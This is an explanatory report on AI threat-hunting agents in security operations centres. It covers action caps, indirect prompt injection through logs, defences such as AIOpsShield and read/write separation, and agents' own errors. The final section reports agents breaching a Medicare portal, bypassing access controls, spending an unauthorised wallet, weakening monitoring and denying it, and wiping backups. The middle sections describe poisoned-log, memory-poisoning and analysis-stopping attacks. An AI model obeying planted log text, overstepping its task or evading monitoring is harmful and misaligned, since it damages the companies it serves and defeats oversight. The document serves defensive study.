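A cap on the agent's actions can keep it from containing a fast-spreading attack. If ransomware reaches 200 laptops within an hour, an agent that may isolate only 20 leaves 180 exposed. When the agent reaches the cap, the system should phone someone who can lift it with a single command. An attacker might also use decoys to make the agent reach its cap early, so laptops, accounts and servers need separate caps.

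The program that holds the write credentials, rather than the model, has to enforce the cap on automatic actions. It should also count every automatic tool's actions toward the same cap. Otherwise, a hunting agent and Defender's attack disruption could each isolate 20 laptops because of the same faulty update.

### Protected systems

For some systems, a person should approve any action, however confident the agent is. If only 90% of an agent's most certain findings are real, it can never meet a threshold above 90%. That rules out autonomous action on any system where C is more than nine times L. The login server's threshold is only 67%, but a person should still approve actions on it because the agent has no record showing it can meet even that.

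At Dana's company, the list might include the login servers, the backups, the payroll service account and the computers that run the production line. It should also include the emergency administrator accounts and the accounts the SOC uses during an incident.

Microsoft's tools support such lists. The company declined to comment on Enriquez's paper, but told CSO Online that customers can exclude particular users, devices or ranges of network addresses from automatic disruption. They can also set the level of automation for each group of devices and reverse any action. Microsoft advises them to make targeted exclusions rather than switch automatic disruption off.

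Every exclusion also helps an attacker who finds out about it. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups now systematically attack backups, login systems and the software that manages virtual servers, which are much the same systems a company would exclude from its own agent's control. Staff should therefore review findings about excluded systems first, even if someone has to be woken up to do it. Excluding a range of addresses is riskier than naming individual systems, because the exclusion also covers any machine an attacker connects within that range.

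The agent can often do something useful without touching the protected system. If an intruder is connecting to the login server from an employee's laptop, the agent can isolate the laptop and leave the server to a person. The threshold for isolating the laptop is much lower, and doing so may stop the intruder long enough for the person to decide what to do about the server.

### Fixed playbooks as a limit

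A fixed playbook can restrict what an agent does even when nobody can predict how it will reason. To isolate a laptop, the agent picks a playbook from a short list and supplies the laptop's name. The playbook then checks the protected list and the cap, isolates the laptop, notifies an analyst and releases the laptop after four hours unless someone extends the isolation. The agent can't add a step or leave out the notification.

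In Google's Security Operations platform, specialised agents analyse alerts and investigate threats, as Business Standard notes, and fixed playbooks handle the response. This lets a customer give the agents freedom in the investigation, where they need to follow unexpected leads, and very little in the response.

A playbook controls how an action happens but doesn't ensure that the action is justified. If the agent names the wrong laptop, the playbook will still isolate it. A playbook also restricts the agent less if it accepts free text, and one that runs "any command the agent provides" on a named machine barely restricts what the agent can do there.

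### Microsoft Perception

Microsoft Perception combines three groups of agents. Red agents simulate attacks to find weaknesses, blue agents sort alerts and investigate, and green agents fix problems and strengthen defences.

"Green" covers several levels of the ladder, so a buyer has to check the level for each action. In July, Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* described green agents as taking corrective action. The Q&A on the current product page says that they prioritise risks and recommend actions. Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* describes early demonstrations in which they wrote fixes for web applications and submitted them as pull requests, which a developer can accept or reject.

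Much of what became generally available in November finds, investigates or ranks problems. The list in Business Standard includes the four blue agents, a red agent that looks for weaknesses, and an agent that decides which weaknesses need attention first. The Risk Reduction Agent and vulnerability shielding were still in preview. Shielding protects systems that lack a software update by temporarily changing network access and permissions. A wrong change could cut off a whole department, so customers have good reason to wait for evidence before they let shielding run alone.

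Microsoft promises that agents will need approval before taking "critical" or "high-impact" actions, but its product page doesn't define either term. TechRepublic points out that customers have to decide which actions need approval. Customers can also set the conditions under which a Perception playbook starts automatically. Microsoft uses "playbook" more loosely than to mean a fixed sequence of steps, so its playbooks restrict agents less tightly than such a sequence would.

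The October additions put more emphasis on fixed controls. Help Net Security describes a design that places predictable limits around unpredictable models, while new "Guardian Agents" watch other AI agents and can recommend containment or apply it themselves. Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, wrote that frontier models "cannot be trusted", according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. She argued that training rewards models for getting results, which can lead them to cheat or ignore an organisation's norms. If she is right, the same applies to Microsoft's own defensive agents, at least where they run on frontier models.

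### Blackpoint's automatic containment

Blackpoint Cyber sells security monitoring to managed service providers, companies that run IT for many smaller businesses. Its agent suspends accounts without asking first. *The Clock Is Ticking*, the company's July 2026 launch post, describes a statistical filter that looks for patterns such as suspicious logins and mailbox rules in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. If confidence is high enough, the agent suspends the account, forces a password reset and disrupts active sessions. It passes everything else to an analyst, along with its reasoning.

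Blackpoint reports that containment takes under two minutes on average and 21 seconds at best. If an agent had suspended Dana's account two minutes after the mailbox rule appeared, it would have prevented the approval of PDF Sync and probably the file-server login nine days later.

It would also have suspended two innocent colleagues, the sales manager at the trade fair and the assistant with the new phone, because their accounts showed the same pattern. If a wrongful suspension costs $1,000 and stopping the fraud saves $50,000, suspending an account is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above about 2%. One of the three cases was real, which is far above that threshold, so the company should accept the two wrongful suspensions.

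The evidence that Blackpoint's agent is accurate is thinner than the evidence that it is fast. Before the agent acted alone, it ran alongside analysts until its recommendations consistently matched their validated judgments. This was sensible, but it shows only that the agent agrees with Blackpoint's analysts, who can be wrong too. Blackpoint hasn't said how often the agent suspends the wrong person.

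Blackpoint Cyber's descriptions of the training data also differ. The launch post mentions millions of accounts and thousands of breaches, while a Blackpoint Cyber (2026) press release from the same day mentions nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches. The agent keeps retraining on analysts' decisions, so its calibration could change after a customer has tested it. Many businesses share the service, and one bad change could suspend people at all of them, so each customer needs its own cap on suspensions.

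### Speed against approval

Supporters of more autonomy argue that attackers no longer leave time for approval, and they often cite a figure from Mandiant. In some attacks, one criminal group breaks in and hands its access to another, which may deploy ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. No approval gate is that fast, and Blackpoint's average of nearly two minutes would also be too slow.

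But the figure applies only to attacks with this division of labour, which made up 9% of the incidents Mandiant investigated in 2025. It also doesn't measure how quickly anyone did damage. Often the first group's malware installs the second group's tools automatically, and the second group starts using them later. In one case, the hand-off came about 70 minutes after the infection, and the second group began working by hand about 45 minutes after that. In another, defenders who were already dealing with a ransomware attack removed a new intruder within two hours, while the damage was still minimal.

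Those cases leave enough time for approval if an analyst is on shift, but not if the security team has gone home for the day. Ullrich similarly says that automatic isolation matters most to organisations with understaffed security teams. Mandiant's two-hour case doesn't support the IT consultant Robert Enderle's claim to CSO Online that human response times are "effectively obsolete".

Ransomware groups often gain administrative control within hours, according to Mandiant, and defenders then often disconnect their own login system to stop the spread. The best argument for early automatic action is that isolating one infected laptop at the start may avoid the need for a company-wide outage later. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, likewise recommends in his summary of *M-Trends 2026* that defenders treat routine malware alerts as urgent and act before attackers start working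 by hand.

However, Mandiant's evidence on speed isn't entirely consistent. One article in the report says that ransomware dwell times, the periods between break-in and detection, have collapsed. But its statistics show that victims discovered 48.1% of ransomware intrusions within a week in 2025, down from 56.5% in 2024.

Waiting for approval also does less harm in a hunt than after a fresh alert. The median dwell time across Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, and for espionage it was 122. Dana's attacker had been inside for 13 days when the SOC found them, and after that long, another ten minutes rarely matters. It can matter if the intruder is about to do something worse, such as divert a large payment, so a hunting agent should look for signs of this and alert someone at once if it finds them.

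Waiting for human confirmation can still let an attack spread. Darktrace, which sells automatic response software, describes an Office 365 attack in which its tool detected the intruder but was set to wait for confirmation before acting. The attacker used the first account to send phishing emails and then took over two more. Darktrace says that disabling the first account would probably have prevented this. However, the company chose the example, and it is unlikely to publicise a case in which its software wrongly locked out a customer.

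The main reasons to keep human approval are that agents can make large mistakes and that little is known about how often they do. United Nations University asks whether the evidence for Perception matches its ambition, and buyers could ask the same of most products in this market. Almost all the sources of evidence about speed are vendors.

| Company | What it sells | Its position |
|---|---|---|
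| Google, which owns Mandiant | Incident response, a SIEM and security agents | Defenders must match attackers' speed |
| Microsoft | Defender and Perception, which it charges for by use | Keep automatic disruption on, and approve high-impact actions |
| Blackpoint Cyber | Monitoring and automatic account suspension | Act alone when confidence is high, and send the rest to analysts |
| Darktrace | Automatic response software | Waiting for confirmation let an attack spread |

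The argument from speed is convincing for reversible actions that cause little disruption on one laptop or ordinary account, where the threshold for acting is low anyway. It doesn't justify letting an agent shut down a login server alone, because the most persuasive cases for speed involve stopping an intruder long before they reach one. Administrator accounts are harder to decide, because an attacker can do great damage with one in ten minutes, but so can an agent that disables the wrong one. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent end the administrator's current sessions alone and ask before it disables the account.

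### Moving an action up the ladder

Microsoft advises customers to start with low-risk uses and expand automation as their confidence grows. To measure that confidence, the SOC can start each action at "recommend" and record what the agent would have done. If 30 of the agent's first 100 proposed isolations turn out to be justified, its precision is 30%, far above the 2.4% threshold for a laptop, and the SOC can let it isolate ordinary laptops alone, up to the cap. The SOC needs a separate record for disabling accounts before it lets the agent do that alone.

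The SOC should also rehearse undoing the action. If the helpdesk has to visit each isolated laptop, which takes two days, a wrong isolation might cost $3,000 instead of $500, and the threshold rises to 13%. If the model changes or the monthly test score drops, the SOC should require approval for the action again until the agent has a new record.

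## Attacks through the data the agent reads

Security telemetry records what intruders type as well as what employees do, so intruders write part of what the agent reads. If the agent treats that text as an instruction, the attacker has carried out an indirect prompt injection. This can undermine every rule about when an agent may act, because those rules all assume that its findings come from trustworthy records.

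### How an attacker's text gets into the logs

Anyone on the internet can try to log in to a company's VPN with an invented username. The login fails, but the log keeps the username. Logs also keep the web addresses that strangers request, the subject lines of their emails and the names of their files. A language model receives its instructions and these records as one stream of text. According to *GuardBreaker* (2026), a post by the security company ESET, today's models have no dependable boundary between the two.

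Blocking an attacker doesn't remove the text, because a firewall may record a rejected request word for word. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) lists other records that outsiders can write to, including alerts, error trackers, phishing mailboxes and support tickets. At the invented manufacturer, Dana's attacker chose the name of the mailbox rule, and whoever made PDF Sync chose the app's name. Either name could have contained a sentence meant for the agent.

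A hunting agent reads more widely than a mailbox agent, so an attacker has many more places to leave text for it. The text can sit there for weeks before a hunt reaches it.

Real pipelines shorten and rewrite fields, so some planted text never reaches the agent. Seymour studied this in a production SIEM for *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference. He catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive processing, then tested whether text in each one reached the agents and influenced them. This design is more realistic than most, though his abstract gives no success rates. He describes three possible outcomes: the attacker steers the agent's conclusion, stops it from reaching one, or turns its tools against the company.

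### What the attacker can gain

An attacker can mislead an agent even if the agent can't change anything. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes text planted in web requests and failed logins, which three AI models then summarised. Each model reported a false source address, and one also blamed a payroll computer. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often the attack works. An agent that reads more sources can use the false address in more of its reasoning, and one that is allowed to isolate machines could cut off the payroll computer while the intruder works elsewhere.

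The second outcome is that the agent stops before finishing its analysis. ESET found a script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contained a request that AI models normally refuse. The group apparently hoped that an AI scanner would refuse and stop before it reached the malicious code.

Large volumes of data can have a similar effect. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) reports a test of seven models on 100 malicious or abusive scripts. The models detected only 12% to 18% of those in files over 3 megabytes, whatever the planted comments contained, because harmless code filled the models' context windows or diluted their contents. Each extra data source brings a hunting agent closer to that limit. If the agent can also close cases, an abandoned hunt may look like one that found no threats.

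An attacker can make an agent take a harmful action only if the agent has permission to make changes. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes an attack that the startup Tenet demonstrated in August 2026. An agent reviewed a web request that Cloudflare's firewall had blocked. It followed instructions in the log, redirected the company's domain to the attacker and reported the problem as resolved. Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An agent with read-only access could not have redirected the domain, even if it had believed the same text.

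### Attempts outside the laboratory

Ghostjacking was a laboratory demonstration, and PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* notes that nobody has confirmed its use against a real company. But in an earlier Tenet experiment, AI coding assistants at more than 100 companies ran the researchers' test code after reading fabricated error reports, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*.

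Criminals and state-aligned groups have tried such attacks, mostly against tools that inspect files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described an early malware sample containing text aimed at AI models, but the text failed against the models the researchers tried. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traced such text through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time. Another sample, which SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* links to North Korea, contains 38 fake system messages intended to make an AI tool abandon its analysis.

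These samples show that attackers expect defenders to use AI, but not that the text fooled a victim's defences. Evidence of such attacks on agents that read logs and can act on them still comes from experiments.

### Telling the agent that logs are only evidence

The easiest defence to add is an instruction to the agent. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested this on debugging agents, which read cloud logs to find faults and can run commands to fix them. Of his 42 log entries and similar records, 32 contained a planted command and 10 were harmless. He gave each to eight models five times, under three sets of instructions, and intercepted the commands so none took effect. The table shows how often five of the models tried to run the planted command exactly as written.

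| Model | Allowed to fix problems | Told to report and not fix anything |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Adding one instruction made models much less likely to run the planted command, but Llama still ran it in almost a third of trials. The right-hand column counts only the commands that models ran. Shah didn't score whether the reports were true, so a model with 0% may still have reported the attacker's false claims as fact.

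Despite its zero in the middle column, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a different dangerous command, of its own devising, in 19% of those trials. It ran none on the harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. The model recognised an injection in 72% of the trials, but noticing an attack didn't reliably keep it from doing something risky. These models are now old, and newer ones may resist better.

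Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, instead measured how planted text affected a model's conclusions. They put the text in synthetic security logs and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model given no tools, to label records, summarise incidents or recommend a response. They compared four types of planted text and four levels of defence, with 120 malicious records in each combination.

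| Defence | False claim of authority, labelling | Imitated log structure, summaries | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Mark each field as untrusted data | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Mark fields and filter suspicious phrases | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Mark fields and restrict the answer to fixed forms | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

The average overstates how well the defences worked, because two of the four types of planted text rarely succeeded even with no defence. For the other two, the success rate fell from about half to just under a quarter with the defences in place.

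Restricting the model to fixed answers also had an unexpected drawback, because a false claim of authority succeeded more often than with marked fields alone. Pandey and Bhujang's explanation is that the model has already read the claim by the time it picks an answer, and when it must choose from a short list, the claim can be enough to make it choose "benign".

Summaries were the weakest point. In the undefended test where the attack succeeded 96% of the time, no summary labelled the attack benign. Most left it out, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. A SOC that only checks the agent's reports for false "benign" verdicts would miss nearly all of these failures. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the fields behind any benign judgment so that a person or program can check them.

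A SOC should mark fields because doing so takes almost no effort and reduces the number of successful attacks. However, the model can still follow malicious instructions in a marked field.

### Scanning for planted instructions

A company can also use a detector that scans text before the model reads it. Shah tried four such detectors on his 32 attacks. Microsoft's caught one, Google's caught none, and an open-source detector caught one but also flagged a harmless log. Amazon's doesn't inspect what an agent's tools return, which is where log text arrives. The detectors caught the same text once Shah removed the log formatting around it.

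The detectors seem to fail because they look for obvious orders to ignore earlier instructions, whereas the best planted text resembles an ordinary repair note. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, reports the same weakness. Their planted text gave a plausible but false explanation of a fault and a "fix" that would weaken the system. Detectors from Microsoft and Meta missed all of it, and a third, DataSentinel, caught 15%.

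None of those three detectors raised a false alarm in their tests, so an alarm deserves attention. Silence from a detector means very little.

### Replacing free text

Pasquini and colleagues' own defence removes the text before it reaches the model. They tested it on agents that diagnose IT faults, using three simulated applications, two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Without the defence, the agents proposed the attacker's fix in 90% of 180 trials. In a smaller test closer to hunting, agents had to look for problems without an alert, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

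The defence, AIOpsShield, works in two stages. Before the agent goes live, the defender sends a harmless marker through every public entry point of an application and notes where it appears in the telemetry, which shows which fields an outsider can write to. AIOpsShield then builds a template for each kind of record. While the agent runs, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, and the original log stays intact for people to read.

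When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. The defence also did little harm to ordinary fault diagnosis. Across 12 tasks with three runs each, the agent succeeded 18 times without AIOpsShield and 17 times with it.

A hunt would probably lose more than those figures suggest, because an intruder's text is often the evidence itself, whereas a username typed by a stranger rarely explains why a server has crashed. In Dana's case, the agent could still link "Rule#7" and "App#3" to the same login session and count how many accounts a password sprayer had tried. But if the labels hide the words "invoice" and "payment" in the mailbox rule, the agent loses the clue that the case is about money. It also can't see that a fake supplier address differs from the real one by a single letter if a label replaces the address.

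Ordinary software can recover part of this information before the replacement. A short program could compare each sender's address with the supplier list and report that one is "one letter away from a known supplier". Another could report that a rule matches financial terms. But somebody has to think of each comparison beforehand, and hunting is useful in large part because it finds unexpected clues. An intruder's commands are even harder to summarize this way, because no short list of features captures what a command does.

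The templates also take work to set up. Three applications together needed 228, and Pasquini and colleagues advise checking the automatically written ones by hand. A company with dozens of log sources would need many more, and an update to any source could add a field that no template covers. Some records may have too little structure for a template.

A lighter approach limits how much log text the model sees. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) presents Sieve, a system in which the model reads a few sample lines and writes code that searches the rest. An attacker's line has to be among the samples to influence that code. For untrusted sources, the paper suggests further controls, such as redacting the samples, having a person review the code, and generating it several times to compare the results. Sieve suits an analyst who reads the results personally, but a hunting agent has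 to read them itself to choose its next query, so planted text in the results could still influence it.

A reasonable compromise is to replace free text in broad searches and show the agent the original only for the few records it investigates closely. The agent should make no changes after reading original text. A SOC can measure how much the replacement reduces recall by running its private test cases with and without it.

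### Separating the reader from the actor

Tenet attributes Ghostjacking to the same AI both reading outside data and being able to act on it. Separate read and write credentials prevent this combination, as long as the program with the write credentials never sees log text.

Shah points out that a debugging agent with read-only access can't run an attacker's code, whatever the logs contain. This protection works even if the model fails to recognise the attack, so a cleverer message won't defeat it.

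The weak point is what passes between the agent that reads and the program that acts. Two agents that exchange free text are not really separate, because an attacker's instructions can pass from one to the other. In Tenet's demonstration against the error tracker Sentry, one AI read a crafted error report and passed on the fake fix in it as its own. A second AI accepted the fix because it came from the first, and ran the attacker's code.

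The reader should instead fill in a fixed form with, for example, the laptop's identifier, the type of threat and the numbers of the supporting records. The form has no room for an instruction, but its entries can still be false. A misled reader could enter the payroll computer's identifier in place of the laptop's, so the program that acts on the form needs its own checks.

This design is somewhat less flexible, because the acting program can't respond to a detail that the form has no field for, such as a doctor using the laptop during an operation. Unusual cases go to a person, who has to open the original records.

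An agent that only reads data can also leak it. Datadog Security Labs' *Q2 threat report, prompt injection, and fwd:cloudsec Europe* summarises the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison argues that removing any one of them prevents the attack. A hunting agent needs both private data and untrusted content, so the SOC has to restrict outside communication. For instance, the agent shouldn't open web addresses it finds in logs, because the request itself could carry data out. Lookups can go through a service that accepts only a file's fingerprint or a bare domain name. These restrictions protect the data, but they don't correct wrong conclusions the agent has drawn.

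### Checking actions against fixed rules

Checking what the agent is about to do has an advantage over scanning what it reads, because dangerous commands tend to follow recognisable patterns even when the text that prompted them looked innocent. Shah found that checking commands partly worked where scanning the logs had failed. He proposes letting the agent read freely, requiring approval for changes, and blocking permission changes and open-ended commands altogether. He expects this to stop most of the attacks he tried, but he didn't test the full scheme.

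*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) uses a fictional AI travel agent to argue for checks inside each tool. The booking system should itself confirm that a payment exists, because an attacker may have persuaded the AI that it does. Similarly, in a hunt, the program that isolates a laptop can first look up the cited records and check that they exist, that they concern that laptop, and that the deciding fact comes from a field outsiders can't write to. An EDR record that a program started is better evidence than a username typed into a login page, though an intruder who controls the laptop may be able to falsify the EDR record too.

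Rules can still allow a harmful action that looks normal. In one of Shah's trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a command as suspicious and removed the address the command would have sent data to. It then ran the rest, which changed a setting on a production system. A rule that only looked for the address would have allowed the edited command.

Approval gates help with such cases, but an agent can mislead the approver too. Pasquini and colleagues saw agents add true details about the system, such as the exact software version, to the attacker's false explanation, which made it more convincing. An approver should therefore see the original records beside the agent's explanation, and the display should clearly mark the fields an outsider could have written.

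### When the analysis stops early

None of these checks helps if the agent stops its analysis. According to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」*, ESET advises treating missing output as a reason to investigate further and never relying on one model alone to determine whether code is safe.

The software around the model can compare the number of records it sent with the number that received a verdict. If the numbers differ, the hunt is incomplete, whatever the report's conclusion. The software can also split long records so that one huge entry doesn't crowd out the others. If the model refuses to process a record, the software should pass it to a second model or an analyst.

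An attacker can also exploit this by planting text that makes hundreds of analyses fail, all of which then go to an analyst. Grouping failures with similar text keeps the workload manageable, and the shared text is a good lead for a hunt.

### Protecting memory and tools

Most planted text affects only one hunt, but text that gets into the agent's memory can affect every later one. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* demonstrated this in October 2025 with a travel chatbot built on Amazon's Bedrock service. The chatbot read a malicious web page and showed the user nothing odd. At the end of the session, a model summarised the conversation for the chatbot's memory and included the attacker's instructions. In later sessions the chatbot followed them and secretly sent out the user's conversations.

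Unit 42 ran its demonstration with Amazon's protective filters off, so it didn't test Amazon's reply that switching them on provides effective protection. Shah's results are a reason to doubt that claim, at least when the planted text is in a log.

A false memory in a hunting agent can do the same damage as a wrong permanent filter, and it may look harmless, such as a note that the attacker's rented server "belongs to the travel agency". A person should therefore approve new memories too. Each entry should list the records it came from and expire after a few months. The SOC may discover the poisoning long after it happened, so it also needs to be able to delete everything the agent has learned since a given date.

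These precautions take staff time, and an agent that forgets will repeat some old false alarms. If nobody has time to review the entries, the SOC can limit memory to corrections that analysts typed themselves. This limit would have blocked Unit 42's route, which relied on an automatic summary.

Tool descriptions need similar care. An agent chooses a tool by reading a short description supplied by the tool's maker. A malicious maker, or an attacker who has broken into the maker's systems, can put instructions there. The agent may read them before it opens any logs, and AIOpsShield doesn't inspect them. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious tool would defeat their defence. A SOC can keep an approved copy of every description and, if one changes, block the tool until somebody has read the new version. This will delay some legitimate updates. It also won't catch a tool that has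 an accurate description but returns deceptive results, so tool output should be treated as untrusted text too.

### When the attacker adapts

Most of these tests used fixed attacks, but a real attacker can change a message that fails. Pasquini and colleagues wrote their attacks for a defender who didn't expect them, then ran the same attacks against AIOpsShield. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the defence and looked for a field without a template. Shah cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences the study tested.

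In a laboratory test, Tenet showed how quickly an attacker can learn. It used one AI to write attacks on another. The attacker learned from each refusal something about the wording the target would accept, until the target ran the attack.

An outsider usually gets less feedback from a hunting agent, because its answers go to the SOC. But an attacker may be able to buy the same product and practise on it. Automatic containment also gives an intruder feedback, because they notice when a laptop drops off the network.

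A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If a message works 5% of the time and an attacker can make 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a message that fails once will often fail again, but the attacker can vary the wording.

Repeated attempts leave traces. Fetterman notes that text meant for an AI must be readable, so defenders can always search for it. Few genuine usernames contain a sentence addressed to a language model, and a rule that flags those that do would take little effort. The rule would miss text that imitates an ordinary error message, the kind that fooled Pasquini and colleagues' agents.

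Repeated attempts by an attacker weaken the defences that rely on the model's judgment, including instructions, marked fields and AI detectors. They are much less effective against withheld permissions or a cap on how many machines the agent can isolate. A local test should therefore let the tester see the agent's responses and revise the planted text several times. The tester should score the agent's conclusions as well as its actions, since an agent that changes nothing may still have wrongly told the SOC that there was no intruder.

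## Harm a defensive agent can cause by its own error

A hunting agent can also do damage through its own error. It can isolate or delete something healthy, dismiss a real intrusion as harmless, go beyond its task, or repeat one mistake across the whole company. Users report some of these errors within minutes, while others stay hidden for months.

Evidence about AI security agents is scarce. A news search in early December 2026 found no outage blamed on one, but the products are new and companies have little reason to publicise such mistakes. United Nations University's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026) noted in August that Microsoft had not yet published a record of how Perception's controls behave when an agent is wrong. The best evidence therefore comes from older security software and from AI agents that do other jobs.

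### Isolating or deleting something healthy

Security software removed harmless files by mistake long before it used language models. In April 2010, a McAfee antivirus update mistook a genuine part of Windows XP for a virus and quarantined it. Affected computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection, so staff often had to repair them in person. In January 2023, a faulty rule in Microsoft Defender deleted shortcuts from users' Start menus and taskbars. The programs were unharmed, and Microsoft released a script that recreated many of the shortcuts.

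When an agent wrongly isolates a machine or disables an account, people notice the error when they next need that machine or account. The owner of an isolated laptop calls the helpdesk the same morning. But if the agent proposes disabling the payroll service account on 3 November and a tired analyst approves it, the error may go unnoticed until the pay run fails on the 27th. After any action on a service account, the SOC should check which jobs depend on it and when they next run.

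An isolated laptop or a disabled account is quick to restore, but a deletion is harder to reverse because it requires a copy of what was deleted. The program that holds the write credentials should therefore save the old state before each change and quarantine suspicious files instead of erasing them. If the agent removed Dana's mailbox rule, the saved copy would also preserve evidence of what the attacker was hiding.

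Backups protect against an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't reach them. Vallas's *Containing AI agents of chaos* describes the PocketOS incident, in which an AI agent was trying to fix what looked like a configuration or credential problem. It found a credential with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and wiped the company's customer database and backups in nine seconds. Vallas works for a security vendor, and the agent was not a threat-hunting agent. But a threat-hunting agent reads many records in which people have accidentally left passwords, so it has more chances than most agents to find one.

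### Closing a real intrusion as harmless

Nobody complains about an alert that the agent wrongly closed, and in the queue it looks like the ones the agent closed correctly. The mistake is usually found later, when another alert involves the same account, someone outside the organization reports a problem, or someone rechecks old cases.

Vendors' figures give little idea of how often an agent closes a real threat by mistake. Stellar Cyber tested its triage agent in customers' networks for 124 days. The agent closed 8,047 alerts as false positives, 64% of its verdicts, and agreed with human analysts 99.7% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026). If the agreement rate covers all of the roughly 12,600 verdicts, the agent and the analysts disagreed on about 38 of them. The figures don't show how many of those 38 were real threats that the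 agent had closed. The analysts could also be wrong, as with Blackpoint's agent.

Random checks often miss rare mistakes. If eight of the 8,047 closed alerts had been real intrusions, a random 5% sample would have had only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. Reviewers should therefore favour closed cases where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those about administrator accounts. In PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, Aaron Bugal, a security chief at Sophos, recommends looking back at completed investigations, especially in the first 90 to 180 days.

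People make the same mistake. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents it was testing, but the on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had seen related behaviour a month earlier, but the people who led the response to an outage in early July didn't recognise its significance. Later that month, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

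Each of those signs may have looked minor by itself. A SOC can connect them more easily by searching closed cases whenever a new alert arrives and reopening any that involve the same account, machine or address. This will also reopen some harmless cases, especially for people who travel a lot, so an analyst may want to limit the search to the past few months.

Reopening a case doesn't undo the harm, because the intruder has had extra time. Suppose the agent had looked at Dana's login on 3 November and decided she was travelling, like the sales manager in Lisbon. When the SOC discovered the error on the 16th, it would have to remove the attacker's access and investigate all 13 days. It would also have to delete any memory or filter based on the wrong verdict, or the next hunt could dismiss the same address.

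### Going beyond the task

An agent can pursue the right goal by means nobody allowed. The best-documented examples come from OpenAI, which set up a public list of such incidents after the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the list contained 19 incidents by mid-October. Most were from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

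An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused it certain information, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. OpenAI told the Australian government by email that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported.

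The slow discovery is more worrying than the damage. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, but OpenAI didn't email the agency responsible until 10 September, and the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The government's systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A company that keeps its logs for 90 days would have had only a week left to examine the original records when OpenAI's email arrived on day 83.

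In another case, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. It wrote down doubts about whether its actions were ethical, but carried on. A separate model that graded its work didn't consistently flag this behavior, and marked some of the agent's answers correct. A third agent expressed similar doubts about permission, then spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. Telling an agent to stay within its task is therefore not enough if it has the means to act outside that task.

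Difficult tasks seem to make this worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board they had built. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that some OpenAI agents have also taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, and that one then wrongly denied doing so.

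These cases are only partial evidence about hunting agents. They involved general-purpose models, and the Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) notes that OpenAI's reports describe individual instances and don't show how often such behaviour occurs. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation group METR, relies mostly on public reports and warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

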